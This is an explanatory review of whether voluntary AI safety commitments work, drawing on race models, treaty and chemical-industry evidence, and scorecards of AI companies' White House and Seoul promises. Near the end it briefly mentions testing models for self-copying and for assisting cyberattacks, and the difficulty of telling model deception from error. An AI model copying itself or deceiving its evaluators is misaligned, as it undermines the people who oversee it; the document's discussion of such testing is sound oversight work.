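A disaster that would ruin every developer can give selfish companies a reason to hold back. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-maximising companies would slow down without government intervention.

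In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. Once the most capable AI is ahead of it, both companies face an ongoing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If full-speed development by both would raise each company's profits by 20% a year, and safety knowledge advances at half the speed of that development, then keeping pace with safety means giving up about 10 percentage points of growth a year. Both companies therefore prefer joint restraint to an endless race if the race carries a disaster risk equivalent to at least 10% a year.

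That preference does not guarantee restraint, because one company might still gain by racing alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low and is no longer stable when the risk is high. In between, each company does what it expects the other to do, whether that is racing or holding back. A credible promise would probably matter most in this middle range, where it could change what the companies expect of each other. However, an explicit agreement between competitors to slow down may conflict with competition law.

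*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies a related model to the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no penalties and does not mention the speed of development. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, and developers would not keep a voluntary pledge on speed. The accord's audits might still improve safety, but if they make safety research more productive, developers respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which cancels 26–34% of the gain.

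These results depend on assumptions about profits and risks that nobody can yet measure, and there is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between a safe step and an unsafe one. The unsafe step moved a player 1.5 times as far but raised that player's own risk of a setback. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that people would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%.

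Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to take an unsafe step after their opponent had taken one. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, about falling behind, was less consistent. After two safe moves, being ahead made players significantly more careful in only one of the two fullest analyses. Participants in a laboratory game are a weak guide to how company boards behave, but their tendency to answer one unsafe step with another fits the idea that restraint depends on what rivals do.

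### Commitments backed by sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) gives a more hopeful account of voluntary promises. In its model, companies race for a large prize. In each round, a company either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves faster, and skipping them increases the chance of a disaster that destroys its own winnings. When skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast and the disaster risk is between about 33% and 78%, the companies would do better as a group if they all took precautions. But companies copy the most successful strategies, which tend to be the careless ones.

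Han and colleagues then let companies commit to precautions before the race. A commitment takes effect only if both sides agree to it. If one company breaks it, the other can slow the offender down at some loss to itself, or an outside institution can do so. Companies that refuse to commit face no sanction. Within much of the range where interests conflict, this arrangement reduced unsafe development. The most successful strategy there was to take precautions only alongside another company that had committed, and to punish that company if it cheated. This kept companies outside the agreement from exploiting the careful ones.

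Those companies go unpunished by design, because at low levels of risk, faster development benefits the companies as a group, and penalising everyone who skips precautions would suppress it. But the model counts a disaster only as a loss to the company that took the risk. It leaves out harm the product does to other people, such as hospital patients or job applicants, so the level of risk it treats as acceptable may be too high for them.

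The word "voluntary" in the title describes only the choice to commit. Once a company in the model has made a commitment, it is bound by it. When sanctions were costly to apply relative to the harm they did to the offender, companies that committed and then cheated could persist. The result therefore supports voluntary agreements only when they carry penalties. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a company's public reputation could serve as a penalty, but someone would have to find and publicise breaches. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) considers this role for journalists and other commentators, who have to choose whether to investigate.

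### Why signatories choose soft law, and why they may comply

Even if binding promises work better, governments and companies keep making non-binding ones. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) define hard law as rules that are precise and binding and that a third party has authority to apply. They find that states, companies and activists often prefer agreements that are weaker in one or more of these respects. This preference need not be cynical. A government that would never let a foreign tribunal rule on its AI industry may accept a declaration, and a company may want to stay free to replace outdated tests.

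Soft agreements can also have impressive compliance records. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) warn against taking such records at face value. They compare treaties to the programmes of school orchestras. An orchestra that rehearses less can still make few mistakes if it chooses easier music, and a government can comply with nearly every treaty it signs if it signs only undemanding ones. They define the *depth* of a treaty as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

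Their argument that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement resembles the two-company game. In the example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. As the cuts become larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37%.

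An easy promise changes the result in the testing game in the same way. Suppose the companies have promised only a brief internal test, a company gains 0.2 by skipping it, and cooperation is worth 1 per round instead of 3. If the chance of detection is one in four, the weight each company must put on the future to keep its promise falls from 0.73 to 0.44. Companies that would abandon a demanding promise could keep this one for years. A developer that had already written a safety framework gave up little by promising to publish one.

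Downs and colleagues found the pattern in arms control. SALT II, between the United States and the Soviet Union, limited launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, as both sides were planning. The scholars they criticise, whom they call the managerial school, reply that most breaches result from ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and that consultation, technical help and transparency deal with these better than punishment does. They also point out that retaliation often hurts parties who have complied. This objection applies to the testing game if it has more than two players, since a company that stops testing because one rival cheated also harms the rivals that did not.

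Neither side has a complete answer. Downs and colleagues admit that some later treaties made deep cuts in weapons with little provision for enforcement, but they question how deep the cuts were, because the Soviet system was collapsing. For AI, the dispute means that we can learn little from a high compliance rate until we know what the companies were doing before they signed.

### Policies that never reach the work

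Game theory treats a company as a single decision-maker, but the executives who sign a promise and the engineers who train the model are different people. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how a policy can remain separate from the work, which is called decoupling, without anyone intending to deceive. Organisations adopt the offices, programmes and procedures that society regards as proper because these bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve results. The procedures often fit the daily work badly. Enforcing them strictly would cause disruption and expose the mismatch, so managers leave employees to sort things out informally.

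Meyer and Rowan expect a gap between an organization's procedures and its work where outsiders struggle to judge the product. A factory whose customers can inspect its output has to keep its procedures consistent with its work. A school or research unit depends more on public confidence and tends to count activities instead of results. In their example, hospitals report that they treat patients but avoid data on how many they cure. Frontier AI is also hard for outsiders to judge, and Microsoft's count of product reviews likewise measures activity.

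They also predict that such organisations will try to minimise inspection, and that outsiders such as trustees and government agencies will often accept this. Most safety frameworks lack internal audit, which is consistent with the prediction, but the industry is young and may not have built its audit functions yet.

Meyer and Rowan do not consider decoupling fraudulent. People who publicly commit to a policy may work harder to make things turn out well, including in ways the formal rules do not cover. A company with a largely ceremonial ethics policy could therefore still have careful engineers, but finding out would require evidence about their work.

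### Principles alone, and the charge of ethics washing

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reaches a similar worry by comparing AI with medicine, whose four classic ethical principles many AI texts resemble. He argues that these principles influence doctors because of what surrounds them:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers' main duty is to their company's shareholders.
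- Medicine has a long professional history that has given it detailed standards of good conduct. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition.
- Ethics committees, licensing bodies and professional societies turn medical principles into decisions about particular cases. AI has no proven equivalent.
- Doctors who breach their duties face legal and professional sanctions.

He adds that developers have to decide for themselves what contested words such as "fairness" mean. Concern for reputation or personal conscience may still lead them to behave well, but he considers it unacceptable for people's vital interests to depend on either.

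The comparison has limits, which Mittelstadt partly acknowledges. Medicine acquired much of its accountability after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research rules followed the Tuskegee study and similar abuses, so the gap he described in 2019 may partly reflect how young the AI field is. The gap has since narrowed somewhat, as companies have created formal ethics roles and the EU has passed a binding law. His claim also covers only principles on their own, so it leaves open whether they help when combined with duties, methods and sanctions. He accepts that a principled approach could count as a success if it led to a legal framework that protected users.

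A harsher criticism is that companies engage in *ethics washing*, using ethical language to appear responsible while avoiding change or regulation. The legal scholar Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, describes how companies' self-regulation and shallow displays of ethics gave the word "ethics" a bad name in technology policy. Mittelstadt finds the charge difficult to dismiss, because corporate declarations give policymakers a reason not to pursue new rules. In the testing game, a company gets this benefit by making the promise, whether or not it keeps it.

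Bietti replies that critics have overreacted with "ethics bashing", which treats moral philosophy as if it were only ethics boards and corporate codes. But someone who calls a company's fairness policy empty relies on a view of what fairness requires. The Oxford philosopher Harcourt (2026) adds in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticism of AI can hide people's own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

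Neither reply refutes the charge against a particular company, and evidence of sincerity would not settle the matter either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that even developers acting in good faith do not have to justify their safety decisions to anyone. Motives are also hard to observe. It is easier to check whether a company opposes a law that would make its promise binding.

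### Predictions to check

These arguments lead to several predictions about what companies will do:

- Companies should keep promises that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a policy by a set date, more often than promises about internal work, such as testing during training. Equal compliance with both would count against the idea that visibility matters.
- Compliance should be highest where a promise asked for little that the company was not already doing. If signatories changed course after signing and similar companies did not, the promise was deeper than this argument suggests. Researchers have made such comparisons in older industries.
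- A company should become more likely to weaken a safeguard after a rival does so, or when it expects one release to decide the market. A company that kept an expensive promise in those circumstances would be evidence of motives beyond short-term profit.
- If decoupling is common, tests of products and engineers' accounts of their work should show little change, however many policies a company adopts.
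- If ethics washing is common, companies should resist laws that contain duties they have already accepted voluntarily. Companies that used soft law to learn what works should object less.
- Adding independent checks or fines to an existing promise should change the conduct of companies that had already made it. If nothing changes, either they were keeping the promise before or the expected penalty is too small.

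## What agreements achieved in other industries

Treaties and industry codes are old enough for researchers to compare members with non-members over many years. The main difficulty is the selection effect, which can work in either direction. A company that joins a safety code may already be safer than its rivals, or it may be a heavy polluter trying to deflect criticism.

### Treaties

The broadest evidence comes from a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, describes the method in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Of these, 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pooled their results and covered 53 treaties.

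Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. A few treaties were associated with harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour and no improvement in health.

Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the research group's own summary, reports that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only design choice with the potential to make treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is discouraging for schemes such as the OECD's questionnaire on the Hiroshima code, which relies on transparency alone, although a finding about governments may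 not carry over to companies.

Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. One likely reason is that trading partners can retaliate, whereas a government can't usefully respond to torture in another country by torturing people itself. Treaties also appeared to have larger effects when researchers evaluated them early. Poirier suggests that the attention surrounding the negotiations may matter more than the law that follows, which complicates the case for sanctions. Treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries also seemed to do better than those with hundreds of signatories.

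The result on enforcement also has a selection problem, because governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding sanctions to a treaty that its members regard as symbolic would achieve less than the comparison implies, or the members would refuse to sign. Global Strategy Lab concludes that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement, but its evidence is a correlation, which can't support so firm a conclusion.

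Some earlier work casts doubt on the bleak result for human rights. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) examines why countries that ratify treaties such as the Convention Against Torture appear to commit more abuses. As The Journalist's Resource explains, monitors now look harder for abuse, search in more places and count more acts as abuse, so a country can improve while its record appears to stand still. After correcting for this, the study found that ratification was associated with greater respect for human rights. That could mean that the treaties helped, that better governments were more likely to ratify, or both. Political scientists were debating this ambiguity well before the 2022 review. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins accept that selection bias is a real problem but dispute the conclusions a critic drew from it.

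An average across a field can also hide a success. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, countries phased out more than 99% of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting substances within about two decades, according to Eos' *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol*. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* credits binding commitments, regular reporting, and both incentives and penalties. But the problem may have been unusually easy. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* calls a problem "benign" when the parties want the same thing, and notes that some scholars classify ozone this way for the European Community. Depth matters here too, because a treaty that asks for what its members already want will have a good record.

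Other effects do not appear in outcome statistics. When Uruguay defended a tobacco-control measure before a tribunal, the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty was of "paramount importance" to its case, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. A treaty can thus protect a national law against legal challenges even if the treaty changes little by itself.

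### The chemical industry's code

Responsible Care, a chemical industry code, is a closer parallel to the AI companies' promises. The industry's US trade association created it in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The association required every member to adopt the code.

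*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a code that contained over 100 management practices but set no pollution target that companies had to meet. A firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

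King and Lenox used emissions reports, which US law has required from manufacturing plants since 1987, to test whether members polluted less. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms over ten years. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

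Dirtier firms were more likely to join, as were larger and better-known ones. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's progress sped up after 1990, but the members' rate of improvement stayed about the same. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and the association could have credited its code for this, but the total doesn't separate members from non-members.

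King and Lenox then tried to remove the selection effect by comparing each company with itself over time. This method, called *fixed effects*, cancels out any lasting difference between companies, such as an old factory that is hard to clean up. The harmful effect of membership was no longer statistically significant, and no benefit appeared either. But the estimate relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and membership grew only from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

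### Separating joining from selection

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a different method to study 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for *instrumental variables*, facts that made a company more likely to join Responsible Care but did not otherwise affect a plant's pollution. One was whether the company already belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Such companies were in Responsible Care largely because they had joined the association for other reasons, such as lobbying.

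As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose 80% of plants whose owners joined the association early end up in the programme, compared with 10% of other plants, and pollution is 7% higher in the first group after adjusting for size and industry. If early membership affects pollution only through the programme, the 70-percentage-point difference in participation must account for the whole 7%. The programme then raises pollution at a participating plant by 7% divided by 0.7, or 10%.

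Another instrument was pressure on a company's other plants. In an earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join the programme, which would bring in its Louisiana plant too, even though nothing had changed in Louisiana. Researchers can then look at what happened to pollution in Louisiana. The reasoning fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and takes it to Louisiana, because the pressure in New Jersey would then affect Louisiana's pollution other than through membership.

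In the published study, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size is equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The working paper, which covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee, gave a weaker result. Its main estimate ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase and was not statistically significant. The increase is therefore uncertain, but even the most favourable end of that range would be a very small benefit.

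Both teams' data have weaknesses. Plants report their own emissions, and researchers have to estimate output because nobody publishes it. King and Lenox relied partly on a production figure that plants supplied, but according to Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, a plant whose output had dropped by a fifth might enter that figure as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial debate over voluntary programmes in general, with some researchers finding that they reduce pollution and others that they do nothing or make it worse. Responsible Care may have worked better on accidents than on routine emissions. Economists who later studied the programme cite *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, as evidence that a code can improve members' performance. A possible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys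 the company's own plant, whereas the neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions. AI companies may likewise keep their promises more carefully where failure would embarrass them than where it would harm people who are not their customers.

### Adding outside checks

An industry representative responded to the criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain outside certification.

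That date allows a better test than joining did, because the association imposed the requirement on all members at once. Researchers can compare how members' plants changed after 2005 with how other plants changed over the same years. The pollution estimates above end by 2001, so they apply only to the uncertified code, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger direct their warning at programmes of that type. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report said his research with Lenox had played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise. If so, outsiders with good data helped the programme in a way that a decade of self-assessment had not. Still, certifying that a company has a management system does not show that its pollution fell.

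The nuclear power industry faced outside pressure much earlier. The scholar Joseph Rees studied its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point to several differences from Responsible Care. The institute had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition among its members. It could also turn to the federal nuclear regulator, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

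### A pledge and a contract

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, resembles the AI principles more than either of these programmes. Companies from any industry pledge to follow ten broad principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The UN can remove companies that fail to report on their own progress, but it does not verify the reports. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2015) compared members with non-members among roughly 3,000 US companies between 2000 and 2010. Members did worse on the costly and fundamental aspects of performance and better only on superficial ones. This pattern is what one would expect from decoupling, though the study covers only US companies and most members are based elsewhere.

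Clothing brands accepted a much stricter agreement in May 2013, after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety was a contract between brands and trade unions that covered 2.5 million workers and let the unions take a brand to binding arbitration. About 200 companies signed, including H&M, Primark and Adidas, according to The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety*.

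Two global unions, IndustriALL and UNI, used that power in 2016. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* describes the two duties at issue in the first case. The Accord required brands to make their suppliers repair hazards by fixed deadlines, and to agree commercial terms that would let the suppliers afford the work. Without the second duty, a brand could demand repairs while paying suppliers too little to carry them out.

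Both brands settled, one in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. IndustriALL reported that the second agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund supporting workers. The repair money comes to about $13,000 a factory at most, a modest sum for structural work. The tribunal closed the cases in July 2018 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, 2018). By then the brands had met all the terms, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018).

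The settlements show that a private agreement can make a multinational pay for a breach in another country. They are weaker evidence of how much safer the factories became, and there was no comparison group of similar factories outside the Accord. The brands' names stayed confidential, so shoppers and investors could not penalize them as well. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a contract covering the outsourced workers who label training data, but the same structure could apply to a promise about testing.

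### What the stronger agreements had in common

| Agreement | Main duty | Who checked | What a breach could cost | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | Management practices, with no pollution target | Members themselves | Expulsion, which the association had never used | No clear benefit for pollution; possibly an increase |
| UN Global Compact | Ten broad principles | Members themselves | Removal for failing to report | US members worse on costly measures |
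| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Safe operation of plants | The institute, with a federal regulator behind it | A shutdown order | Highly successful, in Rees's judgement |
| Montreal Protocol | Phasing out listed chemicals | Regular reporting and monitoring | Penalties and lost incentives | More than 99% phased out |
| Bangladesh Accord | Repairs by fixed deadlines | Inspectors working for the Accord | A claim before arbitrators | Two settlements, both paid |

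The last three agreements gave members duties that someone else could check and set consequences for breaking them. In his Tuck School of Business article, King similarly says that effective programmes are backed by pressure from campaigners or government and evaluate compliance impartially, often through third parties. He adds that they need a forum for changing the rules. Five cases are too few to show which of these features matters most, especially as the successful agreements also had other advantages, such as the limited competition in nuclear power. AI has few leading developers, as nuclear power had few operators, but they compete fiercely.

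An agreement also works better when members lose something by leaving, but only if staying requires something of them. Companies hardly ever left Responsible Care. In the working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, belonging one year raised an otherwise average plant's chance of belonging the next from 1.7% to 91%. Leaving could have sent a bad signal to customers and regulators, and would have meant losing the association's lobbying. But members could ignore the code and stay, because nobody punished them for it. An AI company that would be embarrassed to withdraw from the Seoul commitments is in much the same position.

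### Measuring a chemical and measuring a model

Emissions look easy to measure only because a law made companies report them. King and Lenox studied one of the most measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and they warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no record of what models did that is comparable to these yearly emissions reports for each plant.

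Even with such a record, someone has to decide which releases are worse. King and Lenox compared their toxicity weights with several alternatives and judged them fairly well correlated for total releases. They reported correlations of 0.43 with a scale the US Environmental Protection Agency was developing and 0.13 with a Purdue University scale of harm to humans only (1 would mean perfect agreement). Using the Purdue scale instead did not change their findings. Pollution could therefore be measured well enough to judge the code, although experts disagreed about how to measure it.

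A factory that stops releasing arsenic improves under any sensible set of toxicity weights. Fairness is harder because, as the two standards for lending showed, a lender may improve by one definition only by getting worse by another. Suppose a model assesses 100 men and 100 women, of whom 60 men and 40 women would repay. If it predicts perfectly, it approves exactly those people, so it approves men more often. To approve 50 of each, it would have to refuse 10 men who would repay and accept 10 women who would not.

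A model's honesty is harder to check than a fire door. An inspector can see whether the door is there and go back later to check it again. Someone testing a model's honesty has to choose the questions, know the correct answers and distinguish deception from error. Even then, a model that does well on one set of questions may do badly on another.

AI models also change faster than the institutions that check them. King and Lenox could follow the same plants for ten years. The arbitrations in Bangladesh began in 2016 and produced their first settlement in December 2017. An AI developer would probably have replaced the disputed model by then. An agreement can handle this by applying the duty to every release, for example by requiring an outside test each time. But Responsible Care set duties about process, which companies could meet without polluting less. To avoid the same problem, a testing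 duty would need to include a result that the model has to reach, and the Seoul text leaves companies to set that result themselves.

Computing power is the part of AI development most like a chemical, since it comes from physical chips that inspectors can count. Several proposed treaties would cap the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that such a treaty would have to control any facility with enough capacity to break it. They also warn that as training methods improve, a dangerous model may need less computing power, so more people could build one and inspectors would have more places to watch, a weakness they say chemical treaties do not share to the same degree. They call the level at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws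 lessons for AI from earlier security agreements, expects that an international AI body would need strong technical staff to keep its rules current and might have to rely on other institutions for enforcement.

Updating the tests creates the same difficulty that human rights researchers faced. If evaluators ask harder questions every year, a developer's score can fall even as it improves, but if they reuse the old questions, developers can learn to pass them. Keeping some questions fixed and secret while adding new ones would help evaluators tell whether a developer has improved.

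Many promises about AI are much easier to check than promises of fairness or honesty. Checking whether a developer published its safety policy on time, gave an outside laboratory access before release, or let that laboratory publish its findings is about as easy as checking whether a factory has a fire door.

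## Scoring companies' records against their promises

Several groups have compared what AI companies published with what they had promised. Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive comparison, covering the eight promises that companies first made to the White House in 2023. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers scored all sixteen companies on evidence they had published by the end of 2024.

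### Turning eight promises into thirty questions

The three-page White House document did not say how to judge whether a company had kept any of its promises. Wang and colleagues divided its wording into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had met. News reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count.

Wang and colleagues also had to decide which models to examine. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company whose models never led the industry could argue that the commitments didn't apply to it. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best existing model. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model.

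The promise on societal risks shows how much judgement it takes to turn promises into indicators. Its heading refers to research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination and on protecting privacy. Under it, the companies commit "generally" to five things, four of which became indicators. The fifth, working to manage AI's risks so that people can enjoy its benefits, was probably too broad to score.

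| Indicator | What earned or lost the point | Companies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company empower its trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of its products? | Google and Inflection passed by building safety assessments into the steps before launch and giving staff authority to block malicious users. Adobe described an AI ethics team but not its powers, and failed. | 2 of 16 |
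| Does it advance AI safety research? | Amazon passed because it shared tools for testing and safeguarding models. Adobe's research on fairness did not count. | 12 of 16 |
| Does it advance privacy? | Amazon passed with published research on generating text privately. The search found nothing relevant from Anthropic. | 10 of 16 |
| Does it protect children? | Adobe passed because it blocks known images of child sexual abuse. Meta passed because it works with two child-protection organisations. | 11 of 16 |

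None of the four questions covers bias, although bias appears in the promise's heading. Wang and colleagues gave Adobe no credit here for its fairness research because they did not regard it as safety research. Another team could have read the heading as a promise about fairness and given Adobe the point. Bias does count under a different promise, where one indicator is whether companies report their models' societal risks, and seven of the sixteen did.

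The point Meta received for protecting children is also debatable, since the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting abuse material there. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere.

Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, producing 480 pairs of scores. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Two people who answered "yes" at random about half the time would agree on roughly 50%, so the agreement was much better than chance, but about a quarter of the questions had no obvious answer. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the vague wording of the promises and the uneven detail in the companies' documents. They published a justification for every final score so that readers can challenge individual decisions.

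### The results

The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date, compared with more than fifteen months for the others.

| Promise | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark AI-made images and audio, or record their origin | 4 | 92% |
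| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models, meaning attack them deliberately to find failures | 3 | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

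The paper gives two averages for the security of *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section, and the whole difference comes from Palantir's score. Palantir has all three points in the tables of scores, but the abstract counts it among eleven companies with none. Of the other five companies, three scored two points and two scored one.

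The results section reports the higher average for weight security, but it also gives eleven companies zero and no company full marks, and describes Anthropic as the only company with a documented programme against insider threats. These details fit an average of 17%. The correction would lower Palantir's total from 47% to 37% and barely change the overall average. Weight security has the lowest score with either figure.

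Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Part of this gap exists because membership itself earned a company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that discusses risks. Without those two indicators, the gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to about 30.

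The promises also suited the members better because all six develop leading models, whereas some other signatories mostly build on other developers' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments write separate commitments for companies in different parts of the industry. The White House partly did this in 2024, when it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties in a set of promises about sexual images.

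### Points for nothing, and no points for silence

Watermarking has the highest score largely because the promise did not apply to half the companies. Eight of the sixteen did not develop models that produce images or audio, and Wang and colleagues gave each of them the full four points by default. The other eight averaged about 84%, though Apple scored zero. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of a coalition that sets technical standards for recording where content came from, so they had already invested in the work. The scores do not show whether the watermarks work in real products.

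The default points matter most for companies near the bottom. A company with 11 points out of 30 scores 37%, but if four of those were default points, it satisfied only seven of the 26 indicators that applied to it, or 27%. Without its default points, Anthropic, which made no image or audio models, would fall only from 80% to 77%.

On other indicators, a company that published nothing scored zero. The rule is harsh because only the promise on public reporting, which accounts for seven of the 30 indicators, required companies to publish anything. Adobe tested its image generator internally, for example, but received no point because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. A company may also have good reasons to keep security arrangements secret. Wang and colleagues reply that the promises were prominent and public, and that at least one company documented each security measure.

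A missing document is much stronger evidence of a broken promise if the company had committed to publishing it. Only five of the sixteen companies published safety evaluations of their flagship models. Even OpenAI, which came first overall, did not earn the points for reporting its model's limitations or suitable uses.

Some companies gave themselves more credit than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information because it had published material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting and required something more for information sharing. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but did not specify that these covered its AI systems. Anthropic, by contrast, has a web page listing each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, which at least gives critics specific claims to check.

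Game theory suggested that companies would keep visible promises more often than promises about internal work. The scores seem consistent with this, at 64% for public reporting and about 20% for securing model weights. However, the scoring method would produce this pattern even if companies kept both kinds of promise equally well, because undocumented internal work scores zero.

### Who published a safety framework

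The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework avoids this difficulty because the companies promised publication itself. Four companies later joined the original sixteen signatories. Besides the twelve whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (China), Inflection (United States), Mistral (France) and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates).

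IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count both as failures, bringing the total to eight of the twenty companies as of December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

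The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. It also urges Mistral to publish a full one.

All three Chinese signatories missed the deadline, compared with five of the other seventeen, but this doesn't show that Chinese developers test less. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed separate commitments to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, according to Zhang and colleagues. Chinese regulations also require security assessments of many public AI services, although these mainly concern content and security rather than catastrophic risks.

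But outsiders can see little of this work. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or assist cyberattacks, but it has not disclosed the tests.

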